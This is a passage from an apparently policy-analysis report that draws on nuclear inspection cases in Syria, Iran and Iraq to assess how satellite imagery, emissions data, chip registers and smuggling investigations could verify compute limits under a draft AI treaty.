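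Syria said the building was a military installation with no nuclear purpose, and later said it was related to missiles. By the end of October 2007, workers had removed much of the equipment, demolished the rest and levelled the site. The inspectors visited in June 2008. Syria then stopped cooperating on the matter, so the IAEA relied mostly on pictures, one set of samples and what its inspectors had seen during that visit.

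The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) compared the building with known reactors. A photograph of the bombed building supported the allegation that Syria had added sections of wall and roof to hide its shape. Without these additions, the building's dimensions were similar to those of the reactor at Yongbyon. Part of the building was below ground. Pictures taken soon after the bombing showed the remains of a large central hall and what looked like radiation shielding and a spent fuel pond. Governments supplied some of these pictures, but the IAEA also bought a radar image itself, which was consistent with theirs.

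The water pipes were useful evidence because Syria had given a specific account of them. Its officials said the pumps on the river supplied a civilian treatment plant 5 km away. Before the bombing, however, no pipe connected the pumps to that plant. One pipe ran from the pumps to the building and another from the building back to the river downstream, as a reactor would need for cooling. The pumps could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor. After the bombing, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and connected the pumps to the treatment plant.

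The samples contained a significant number of particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles. Munitions that contain uranium normally use depleted uranium, the residue of enrichment, and the IAEA judged from the particles' shape and distribution that the munitions were an unlikely source. The inspectors also found graphite, which such reactors contain in large amounts, but the particles were too small to test for purity. The stainless steel they found was suitable for a reactor but also has many other uses.

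In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. It noted that absolute proof is impossible in such work and that it has to draw reasonable inferences. It could not assess three other places supposedly linked to the reactor. Its Board found Syria in breach by 17 votes to 6, with Russia and China voting against.

### Finding the fuel

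A reactor that was nearly ready should have had fuel waiting for it, but nobody had found any, which left a gap in the accounts. In 2013 Ynetnews reported that experts had compared the Syrian reactor with the one at Yongbyon and estimated that it would have needed about 50 tonnes of natural uranium. A rough check gives the same answer. The IAEA estimated that the Syrian core had 843 fuel channels. Yongbyon's had 812 and held about 48 tonnes, so 843 similar channels would hold about 50 tonnes.

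Suspicion fell on Marj as Sultan, a site near Damascus where someone had cleared a large orchard for no obvious reason. Arms Control Wonk's *Assad's Uranium Inventory* (2013) pointed out that no one looking for the uranium was known to have seen it.

Inspectors finally sampled the three related sites in 2024. In September 2025, the IAEA reported that there was processed uranium at one of them (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria*, 2025). By then the Assad government had fallen, and its successor had promised the agency unrestricted access.

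On 17 July 2026 Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA about an undeclared site. Davenport (2026) writes in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* that American officials had told the press the material there was uranium oxide. Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* that inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. The 2013 estimate was only about 10% too low.

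Excavators at Al Kibar also uncovered the cooling system, which the IAEA said was consistent with a reactor's. According to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), the IAEA now says that one of the three related places was for making fuel or preparing the uranium for it, and the other two were for storing construction materials. It says Syria had also planned to reprocess fuel at one of the stores.

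The IAEA took less than four years to conclude that the Syrian site was "very likely" a nuclear reactor and another fifteen to confirm it. Confirmation depended on a change of government. Some questions remain open. In *Syria*, the British statement to the Board, Farrey (2026) asked for more information about where the uranium came from. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor was well suited to making bomb material, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

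### Contamination in Iran

Iran's material accounts had a small gap in 2003. Iran had imported uranium hexafluoride in 1991 without declaring it. Centrifuges enrich this gas by raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. When inspectors checked the cylinders, 1.9 kg of the gas was missing. Iranian officials said it had probably leaked through faulty valves.

They also said that Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, had made centrifuge parts but had never used nuclear material. The inspectors asked to take swipe samples there, but Iran delayed them until August 2003, after workers had substantially altered the premises. The swipes still picked up particles of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop using the missing gas.

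A few small tests could not explain the highly enriched particles. Iran said these had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, although it had earlier claimed to have developed its centrifuges itself. Secret production of bomb-grade uranium could also have left such particles, so the IAEA needed something to compare them with. In 2005 Pakistan, where the parts had come from, sent the agency similar components. Their contamination tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched uranium, but it did not settle the origin of all the particles, particularly the low-enriched ones.

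Iran's explanation that the contamination was imported was therefore mostly right about the most alarming evidence, but its claims that the gas had leaked, that Kalaye had never used nuclear material and that the centrifuges were entirely domestic were false. An investigator who rejected everything Iran said after catching it in one lie would have wrongly concluded that it had already made highly enriched uranium.

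A second dispute began in September 2018, when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran. Iranian media called it a carpet-cleaning business. Satellite images showed that containers had left the site and that someone had scraped the ground. Inspectors took samples in February 2019 and found particles of processed natural uranium. Further analysis found particles of low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium.

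Iran later suggested that outsiders might have contaminated Turquzabad as sabotage. The IAEA did not find Iran's explanations technically credible, and in May 2025 it concluded that Iran had used the site until 2018 to store nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from an old undeclared programme. The agency still did not know where the contents had gone. In June its Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the next day Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites.

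Those attacks, which the United States later joined, left a much larger gap in the accounts. Murphy reports that the IAEA estimated Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% just before the attacks, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. As of September 2026 inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites, so they could not say how much was left.

### Reading Iraq from above

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors in Iraq discovered a large nuclear weapons programme that both the IAEA and Western intelligence agencies had underestimated. Iraq also secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons that year and kept poor records of the destruction. Inspectors left in 1998 and did not return until November 2002. In the meantime, American analysts worked largely from satellite images and were determined not to miss a hidden programme again.

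Some of the images showed tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used trucks of this type to move chemical weapons before 1991, and analysts took them as a sign that it was doing so again. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb examined the mistake in 2005 and found that such trucks also had ordinary uses, including carrying water. Analysts had also reported a rise in activity during 2002, but American satellites had begun photographing the depots more often, so they would have recorded more trucks even if activity had not changed.

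Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, showed the Security Council pictures of one such depot on 5 February 2003. Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA during the North Korean dispute and now led the UN's chemical and biological inspectors, replied nine days later. Blix said the two pictures had been taken several weeks apart and the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine.

Inspections did not support the nuclear claims either. Officials had pointed to new or rebuilt structures at old nuclear sites. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the IAEA, reported that after 218 inspections at 141 places, his inspectors had found no sign of renewed nuclear work in any of the buildings identified in satellite images. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no stocks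 of chemical or biological weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

The analysts misjudged a likelihood ratio. They asked how probable the trucks were if Iraq was moving chemical weapons, but gave too little thought to how often the same trucks would appear at a depot with no chemical weapons. They also tended to treat the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. This breaks the rules of probability, because if finding weapons at a site would make the accusation more likely, finding none must make it at least slightly less likely.

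Gaps in Iraq's accounts could also be mistaken for proof that the missing material existed. One Iraqi document implied that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Hans Blix warned the UN Security Council not to conclude that the agent existed, though he did not rule it out.

### How the three kinds of evidence fit together

Satellite images show inspectors where to search, but it is often hard to judge from above what a building is used for, as it is with data centres. Swipe samples identify a material and sometimes its age, but someone has to get inside to take them. An account that doesn't balance shows how much material to look for, but not where. Each method helps narrow down what the others leave uncertain. In Iran, a leaking valve was a reasonable explanation for 1.9 kg of missing gas until inspectors found enriched uranium in a workshop that made centrifuge parts.

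The order of the evidence also matters. The IAEA could defend using American satellite pictures of Yongbyon because its own samples had already contradicted North Korea's declaration. At Al Kibar, the accusation came from governments hostile to Syria, but the uranium particles and water pipes gave the IAEA its own reasons to take the accusation seriously.

Investigators can multiply the likelihood ratios of several traces only if the traces could not all mislead them for the same reason. The American pictures of Iraq and the gaps in its accounts seemed to confirm each other, but analysts had assumed Iraq was hiding weapons when they interpreted both. The inspections of 2002 and 2003 tested that assumption directly and lasted less than four months.

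## AI data centres seen from outside

Water pipes helped identify the reactor at Al Kibar, because a reactor has to get rid of heat. An AI data centre does too, since almost all the electricity its chips use turns into heat. At most large sites the cooling machinery stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

The research group Epoch AI uses those tools to estimate how much computing power large AI data centres contain. Its public map covers 96 sites, with a combined power capacity of 15.1 gigawatts for the computers alone and 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is about 11 gigawatts.

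### From a news report to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers find data centres by starting with company announcements, news, databases and social media posts, which may name only a county, and then searching satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

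From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. The researchers look for three features that together set it apart: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation.

American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their generators, and the permit documents give the number of generators and each one's capacity. Some also include blueprints and the owner's name. Backup generators often cover a site's full load, so their total capacity gives a first estimate of how much power the site needs. Some of the largest sites have much less backup, so a second estimate is needed.

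The second estimate comes from the cooling equipment. Jean-Stanislas Denain, an Epoch AI researcher, told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group concentrates on cooling because it often has little other information about power. In images with pixels of 30 cm or less, the researchers count the cooling units, count the fans on each and measure the fans' diameter. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these figures into the heat that each unit can remove. Then

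IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power that the computers and their network equipment use. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To get the whole facility's power, the researchers multiply IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless they have better evidence.

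The last step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads for servers and network)

This step requires knowing the type of chip, which owners often don't disclose. When they don't, Epoch AI assumes that a new building contains the chips its owner was buying about three months earlier.

### How far to trust the fan count

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the site lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion and within 1% of the model's estimate.

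Few checks are this direct. Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. But the researchers had tuned the model on those same reference values, which explains some of the agreement. They estimate that 80% of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

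Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Independent sources help catch such mistakes. For the OpenAI data centre in Abilene, Texas, six estimates based on substations, cooling, chips and other evidence ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

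Even a correct figure for cooling capacity may overstate the computing inside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building there at 79 MW of IT power, which is roughly what three of the seven cooling towers could handle. The other four may be spare or meant for later use.

The Omaha entry also shows how much depends on the assumed chips:

| Building | In operation from | IT power | H100-equivalents |
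|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| Total | | 237 MW | 199,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the third building has nearly three times the computing power of the first for the same electricity, but only because it assumes that Google filled the third with newer chips. The satellite images might look the same if Google had put older chips in the third building, or had since put newer ones in the first.

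### What 100 MW could compute in 90 days

The Omaha figures give about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. They make it possible to estimate the largest training run that a 100 MW site could complete in 90 days, on these assumptions:

- The 100 MW is all IT power, and the site has the same mix of chips as Omaha. It then holds about 84,000 H100-equivalents.
- Each one performs 989 trillion operations a second, the H100's top speed at 16-bit precision.
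- The chips achieve 40% of that speed on average, including interruptions.
- They all work on one training run for the full 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds.

The total is

84,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|
| The chips use 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| All the chips are like those in Omaha's third building | 4.3 × 10^26 |
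| The 100 MW includes cooling and other overheads (factor of 1.2) | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| The chips are like those at Huawei's Horinger site in China | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| The estimate of power is wrong by a factor of two | 1.3 to 5.2 × 10^26 |

The choice of numerical precision affects the estimate as much as the whole uncertainty in the cooling model does. Epoch AI defines its H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed and believes that most leading developers now train at that precision, so the basic estimate is probably low. The Horinger figure comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which estimates that 170 MW there supports only 81,000 H100-equivalents.

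None of these differences would matter for the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The site in the basic estimate would pass the limit in about eight hours. If the estimate were ten times too high, the site would still pass it in less than four days. An investigator could say with confidence that the site was able to break the rule, but would need other evidence to show that it had done so.

### Images against announcements

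Companies' own statements are the easiest source of information about a data centre, and images can be used to check them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) did this for two sites. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's map, so the study is not a fully independent test of the method.

The first site was a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. On 15 October 2024 the developer, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the day before confirmed it. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April showed that builders had not yet laid all the foundations, and what looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

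The company had also originally promised that the centre would be running by the third quarter of 2025, but in November workers were still building the roof. By then Khazna had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the 18 to 30 months that such projects usually take. The contradictions look more like optimistic publicity than an attempt to hide something.

The second case involved a legal limit. At its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI was operating under permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. In the spring of 2025, photographs from a hired aircraft showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Overhead pictures could expose this breach because the permit limited the number of large outdoor objects. A limit on FLOP could not be checked by counting objects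 in a photograph.

The Federation of American Scientists found images much better for following construction than for following what happens afterwards. A finished building changes little from outside, but there are some signs of activity. At Horinger, Epoch AI judged that buildings had started up from the coloured smears that moving fan blades left in the images and, at one building, from cars that had appeared outside. Water vapour above some of the towers later suggested that they were still running.

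### Exhaust, heat, electricity and water

Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis, gets its electricity from gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) measured the turbines' exhaust with TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that maps air pollution over North America every hour.

A single hourly image was too noisy to show the plume reliably, so the researchers rotated the images to align the wind direction, averaged them over two weeks, and subtracted the pattern from before the turbines arrived. They first detected a plume in December 2025. From March to mid-August 2026, emissions averaged about 870 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour, 19 times the rate implied by the permit for the site's permanent turbines.

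An older power station 1.5 km away, an obvious alternative source, emitted only about 20 kg an hour according to its own monitors. Winds were about 15% weaker than a year earlier, which could have let pollution build up, but nitrogen dioxide within 10 km had risen by 50%.

The method worked because most of the turbines lacked equipment for cleaning their exhaust. If emissions had been at the permitted level of 47 kg an hour, Gauld and colleagues would have detected nothing. A secret site with clean turbines or grid power would leave no such plume.

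A running data centre cannot easily avoid giving off heat, so thermal cameras can show whether a building is in operation. Epoch AI sometimes uses drones with these cameras. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists expects this resolution to be enough to show warm roofs, chillers and substations, but did not test it. Factories and power stations also give off heat, so thermal imaging is more useful for telling whether a suspected data centre is switched on than for finding one.

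An AI data centre's electricity records would show a large load that hardly varies between day and night, which is unusual for a commercial building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the other customers with that pattern: cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that run around the clock. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. An investigator would also need the utility's cooperation, and a state that was breaking an agreement might own the utility.

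Water use is a weaker sign because it depends on the type of cooling. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that cooling towers evaporate water to carry off heat, while air-cooled chillers blow air over refrigerated coils and can reuse much more of their water. Two data centres with the same chips may therefore use very different amounts of water.

### Who is using the chips, and for what

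A researcher with a perfect estimate of a site's chips may still not know who is using them. Cloud companies rent capacity to AI developers, often under secret contracts. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. If an agreement limited what each developer could do, investigators would need access to the contracts or the computers.

It is just as hard to tell from outside whether the chips are used for training or inference. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference, with no current plans for training. Satellite images could confirm that the building exists, but not that DeepSeek had kept to the plan.

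In principle, the rise and fall of a site's power use might distinguish the two. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a government is trying to mislead the inspectors, even with measurements taken at the chips. Measurements from outside combine the power use of everything running in the building, which makes separate workloads harder to tell apart.

### What the map misses

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its map covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. A year earlier, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) had reported 13 sites covering about 15%. This rapid growth suggests that much of the missing capacity is unmapped because researchers have not reached it yet, not because it is secret. They concentrate on the largest sites, and most of the mapped sites are in the United States.

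Some data centres are hard to assess from outside even when their location is known. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans visible from above, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as owners use more power in each room.

Smaller sites are the bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten work through what an observer would see at each size:

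| H100-equivalents | Power | What stands outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The estimate that detection becomes reliable at about 10 MW rests on one test of a program that searches satellite images for data centres. The program found every data centre in the test above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to fix the boundary precisely, and the test used only ordinary, undisguised data centres.

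The table also does not show the problem of false positives. In the United States, 43% of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, against 3% of the rest, but there are so many smaller buildings that 3% of them would still make a very long list of suspect buildings.

An existing industrial plant would hide a data centre better than a new building would. It may already have a substation, a heavy, steady load and cooling equipment. The operator could leave out the backup generators and accept that a power cut would interrupt the work. Satellite images might then show only some extra cooling units. Electricity use far above what the plant's output required would be a stronger clue, but detecting it would require utility and trade records.

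*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that governments are less likely to hide data centres underwater than underground or in sites disguised as industrial facilities. Seawater could cool 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a cable could supply the 150 to 200 MW they would need. Satellites would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water.

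Maintenance is the main obstacle. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, and technicians have to fix many of these faults by hand. Building the site would also attract attention. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables required. Commercial ships also carry transponders that outsiders can track.

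### Can anyone hide a frontier-scale site?

Epoch AI argues that the largest data centres are much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. Their cooling systems are visible from space, and building the centres takes thousands of people from many organisations. About 3,000 workers were at the Abilene site in July 2025.

This is convincing for sites of hundreds of megawatts. But Epoch AI's success in mapping them is weaker evidence than it looks, because most owners were not hiding their sites. They issued press releases and applied for permits, which the researchers often used as starting points. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centres may look too generic to find from images alone if nobody knows roughly where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but say that nobody can rule out hidden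 sites of 10,000 to 100,000 if the owner is actively concealing them.

Scher and Thiergart, who would rather track chips, worry mainly about smaller sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a government could hide one fairly easily. They also point out that most data centres are not used for AI. Inspecting every building above a certain size would waste effort and might expose classified government networks.

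Evasion also gets easier over time as chips become more efficient. By one estimate, chips' computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so in five years the computing of a 6 MW cluster would need only about 0.6 MW. Epoch AI's assumptions about the buildings at Omaha imply almost the same rate.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are considering data centres of different sizes. The size that inspectors need to detect depends on the limit in the agreement. On the assumptions of the 100 MW example, 5,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in six days, so inspectors who could find only huge sites would miss serious violations. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the same cluster would need 19 months, and a violator in a hurry would have to build a larger, more visible site or link several sites. Chip tracking is therefore more important under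 a strict limit than a loose one. Baker and colleagues suggest combining images with inspections of suspect sites, which would also help to distinguish data centres from cold stores and factories.

### Going back to old images

Investigators who learn of a site years later can still examine images from the time. The Federation of American Scientists notes that older images are easier for the public to get than new ones. Older images can also show things that are no longer visible, such as foundations that may reveal, before the roof goes on, where the rows of computers will stand. Epoch AI traced the Omaha site back to November 2021, when the land was cleared. The exhaust study relied on old readings to establish what the air over Memphis was like before the turbines arrived.

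The archive is uneven, however. The European Sentinel-2 satellites take frequent free images, but their ten-metre pixels, which show buildings and cleared land, are too coarse to show cooling fans. Sharper images may not exist for a site that attracted no interest at the time. Even for well-known sites, some dates are estimates. Epoch AI estimated when Omaha's first building began operating partly by adding six months to the date its roof was completed.

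After the owner has removed the machines, old images can still put an upper limit on how much computing the site could have done, because they show how much cooling it had and for how long. They could refute a claim that a building was only ever a warehouse. They cannot show which chips the building held or what ran on them, and chips leave no trace comparable to the uranium particles that inspectors find in soil. A whole training run can also fall between two observations. The log for Horinger has no entry from 11 June 2025 to 5 March 2026, a gap almost long enough for three 90-day runs in a row.

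## Chips, money and people behind an undeclared AI project

Satellites can miss a site with a few thousand chips. But people had to make, sell, ship, pay for and install those chips, and most of these steps leave records away from the site. Investigators can follow these records without knowing where the site is.

### Counting chips like plutonium

An agreement could account for AI chips much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. The manufacturer would register each chip's serial number, sellers would report changes of owner, data centres would report what they had installed, and recyclers would certify what they destroyed. Then

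missing chips = chips at the start + chips made − chips destroyed − chips counted at the end

For a single country, inspectors would also add imports and subtract exports.

The table shows an invented worldwide balance in which every chip is as fast as an H100. The total is realistic, because scaling up Epoch AI's map to the whole world, assuming as much computing per megawatt as at Google's Omaha site, gives about 28 million H100-equivalents.

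| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| In use or in storage on 1 January | 16,000,000 |
| Made during the year | + 10,000,000 |
| Destroyed, with a certificate | − 1,000,000 |
| **Should exist on 31 December** | **25,000,000** |
| Counted in declared data centres | 24,000,000 |
| Counted in warehouses and in transit | 750,000 |
| **Missing** | **250,000** |

The inspectors have found 99% of the chips, but the missing 1% is still far more than a violator would need. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, about 130 H100s could reach their draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and 1,900 times that many are missing. To notice 130 missing chips from the totals alone, inspectors would need a count accurate to one chip in 190,000. Under a looser limit of 10^26 FLOP, a violator would need 13,000 chips, and a count accurate to one chip in 1,900 would be enough.

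Much of a gap like this could be innocent. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) calculates from Meta's Llama 3 training run that hardware fails about once per 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, 25 million chips running all year would have 4.4 million failures. Technicians can repair most of them, but if in 6% of cases someone threw away the chip and forgot the certificate, that would explain all 250,000 missing chips.

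Missing chips are easier to trace than missing plutonium because serial numbers link each chip to its last known owner. If the 250,000 missing chips were scattered among thousands of companies, bad bookkeeping is the likely cause, but if 12,000 of them last belonged to one new company, investigators know to start there.

They don't have to check everything when they get there. If a share f of the chips an owner reports is missing, a random sample of n chips will include at least one missing chip with probability

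1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If 5% of the chips are missing, inspectors need to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding a gap, and if 1% are missing, they need to check 299. But the inspectors have to choose the chips themselves and make sure that each one is real.

The first line of the table is the harder problem, because a new register can include only the chips that owners report or inspectors find. Chips that smugglers moved before the register existed might never be counted, like the fuel that North Korea left out of its declaration.

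### The dummy servers

American law already requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have had to get past checks much like these. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with diverting an American manufacturer's servers, the computers that hold the chips: a co-founder of the company, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. The allegations appear in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

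Prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. They say at least $510 million worth was sent over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

The server maker's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. By then the real servers were gone, and the defendants had allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working dummy servers. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates a later inspection by the US Commerce Department to December 2025. Before that inspection, the broker and another man allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to dummies, and surveillance cameras recorded the two men.

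An inspector who only reads labels would be almost as likely to pass a room of dummy servers as a room of real ones, so a pass would be very weak evidence. Switching on a few machines chosen at random would have been a much better test. How much notice the owner gets also matters. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the government choose among several ways of checking on exported chips, including "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspectors should come at random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the hair dryer case supports the argument.

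When they announced the charges, prosecutors did not say what had first alerted them. The evidence they described included false documents naming the South-East Asian company as the final user, the camera footage, and encrypted messages about quantities and delivery addresses in China.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese executive to the case. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), he used his companies as a front for orders that were really for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and for customers in China. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes how this allegedly got around a compliance hold that the server maker had put on Megaspeed in about February 2025. After the hold, the co-founder allegedly asked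 the broker to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

The broker pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to break the export laws. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the other two defendants are fugitives. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

Prosecutors have given the value of the servers but not the number of chips. Rahman prices an H100 at $25,000, or $41,000 with its share of the server. At the higher price, the $510 million would have bought about 12,000 H100s. Newer chips cost more and are faster, so the true number of chips may be lower and the computing power higher. Chips with the power of 12,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit in about a day. Ten months passed between those shipments and the first charges, long enough to reach the limit about 300 times.

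### Smaller cases and the total

In a smaller case in November 2025, prosecutors charged four people, two of them living in Florida, with smuggling Nvidia chips and, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*, with money laundering. MCAC's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), a notice from a Maryland security centre, quotes a Justice Department official who said they had falsified paperwork and created fake contracts. The indictment listed 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, that had reached China, and more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from there. Agents stopped two further shipments. Four hundred A100s have the computing power of about 126 H100s, so even this small scheme delivered roughly enough chips to break the draft treaty's limit in three months.

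Other investigations were also slow or came after large shipments. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes an alleged plot to send servers through Thailand that began in mid-2023 and led to charges only in 2026. The case documents include a purchase order from December 2023. The Wire China reported on a ring that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before prosecutors announced in December 2025 that they had broken it up.

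Prosecutors' figures are a minimum because they cover only the smugglers who were caught. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. This doesn't include the large shipments of spring 2025. The range is wide because nobody keeps a full record of where chips go after they are sold.

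Investigators could start with Nvidia's own records. In May 2025, US officials asked the company for its Megaspeed sales records, and it stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). When members of Congress interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 1 December 2026, he could not recall or did not know how many chips Megaspeed had bought, according to the Republican majority on their committee. Two days later, Huang told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

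### What works against companies and what works against states

Rahman's simulation suggests that developers could exceed the proposed limits by spreading training over many small sites, at extra cost. This makes large buildings less useful as a clue and the chips, money and staff more useful. Rahman rated several countermeasures by how well they would work against two kinds of violator:

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states |
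|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

A chip register works well against a training run spread across many sites, because spreading it out wastes computing power, so the violator needs more chips in total and has more to hide. A location check would measure how quickly a chip responds to a trusted computer. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is nearby. But today's chips lack this feature. A state can also get chips in ways that few companies can, such as making its own or smuggling them on a large scale.

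Rahman also recommends financial intelligence but does not rate it. A company that secretly buys millions of dollars' worth of chips leaves invoices, bank transfers and import records. Splitting the order into small purchases may not hide it, since money laundering investigators look for deposits split up to stay below a reporting limit. Rahman calls such spending easy to detect "when done by private entities in market economies". A state, however, could pay from a secret budget through banks it controls. If it bought from its own factories, there would be no customs record either.

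Challenge inspections get the same rating against companies and states. Even one hidden site could contain evidence about the rest of the network. But a state can turn foreign inspectors away, as North Korea did in 1993, while a company can't easily keep out its own government's police. Rahman cites the precedent of short-notice inspections that let the United States and Russia each visit the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Those visits were to declared bases, so they are weak evidence of how a government would respond to a demand to see a site it had denied having.

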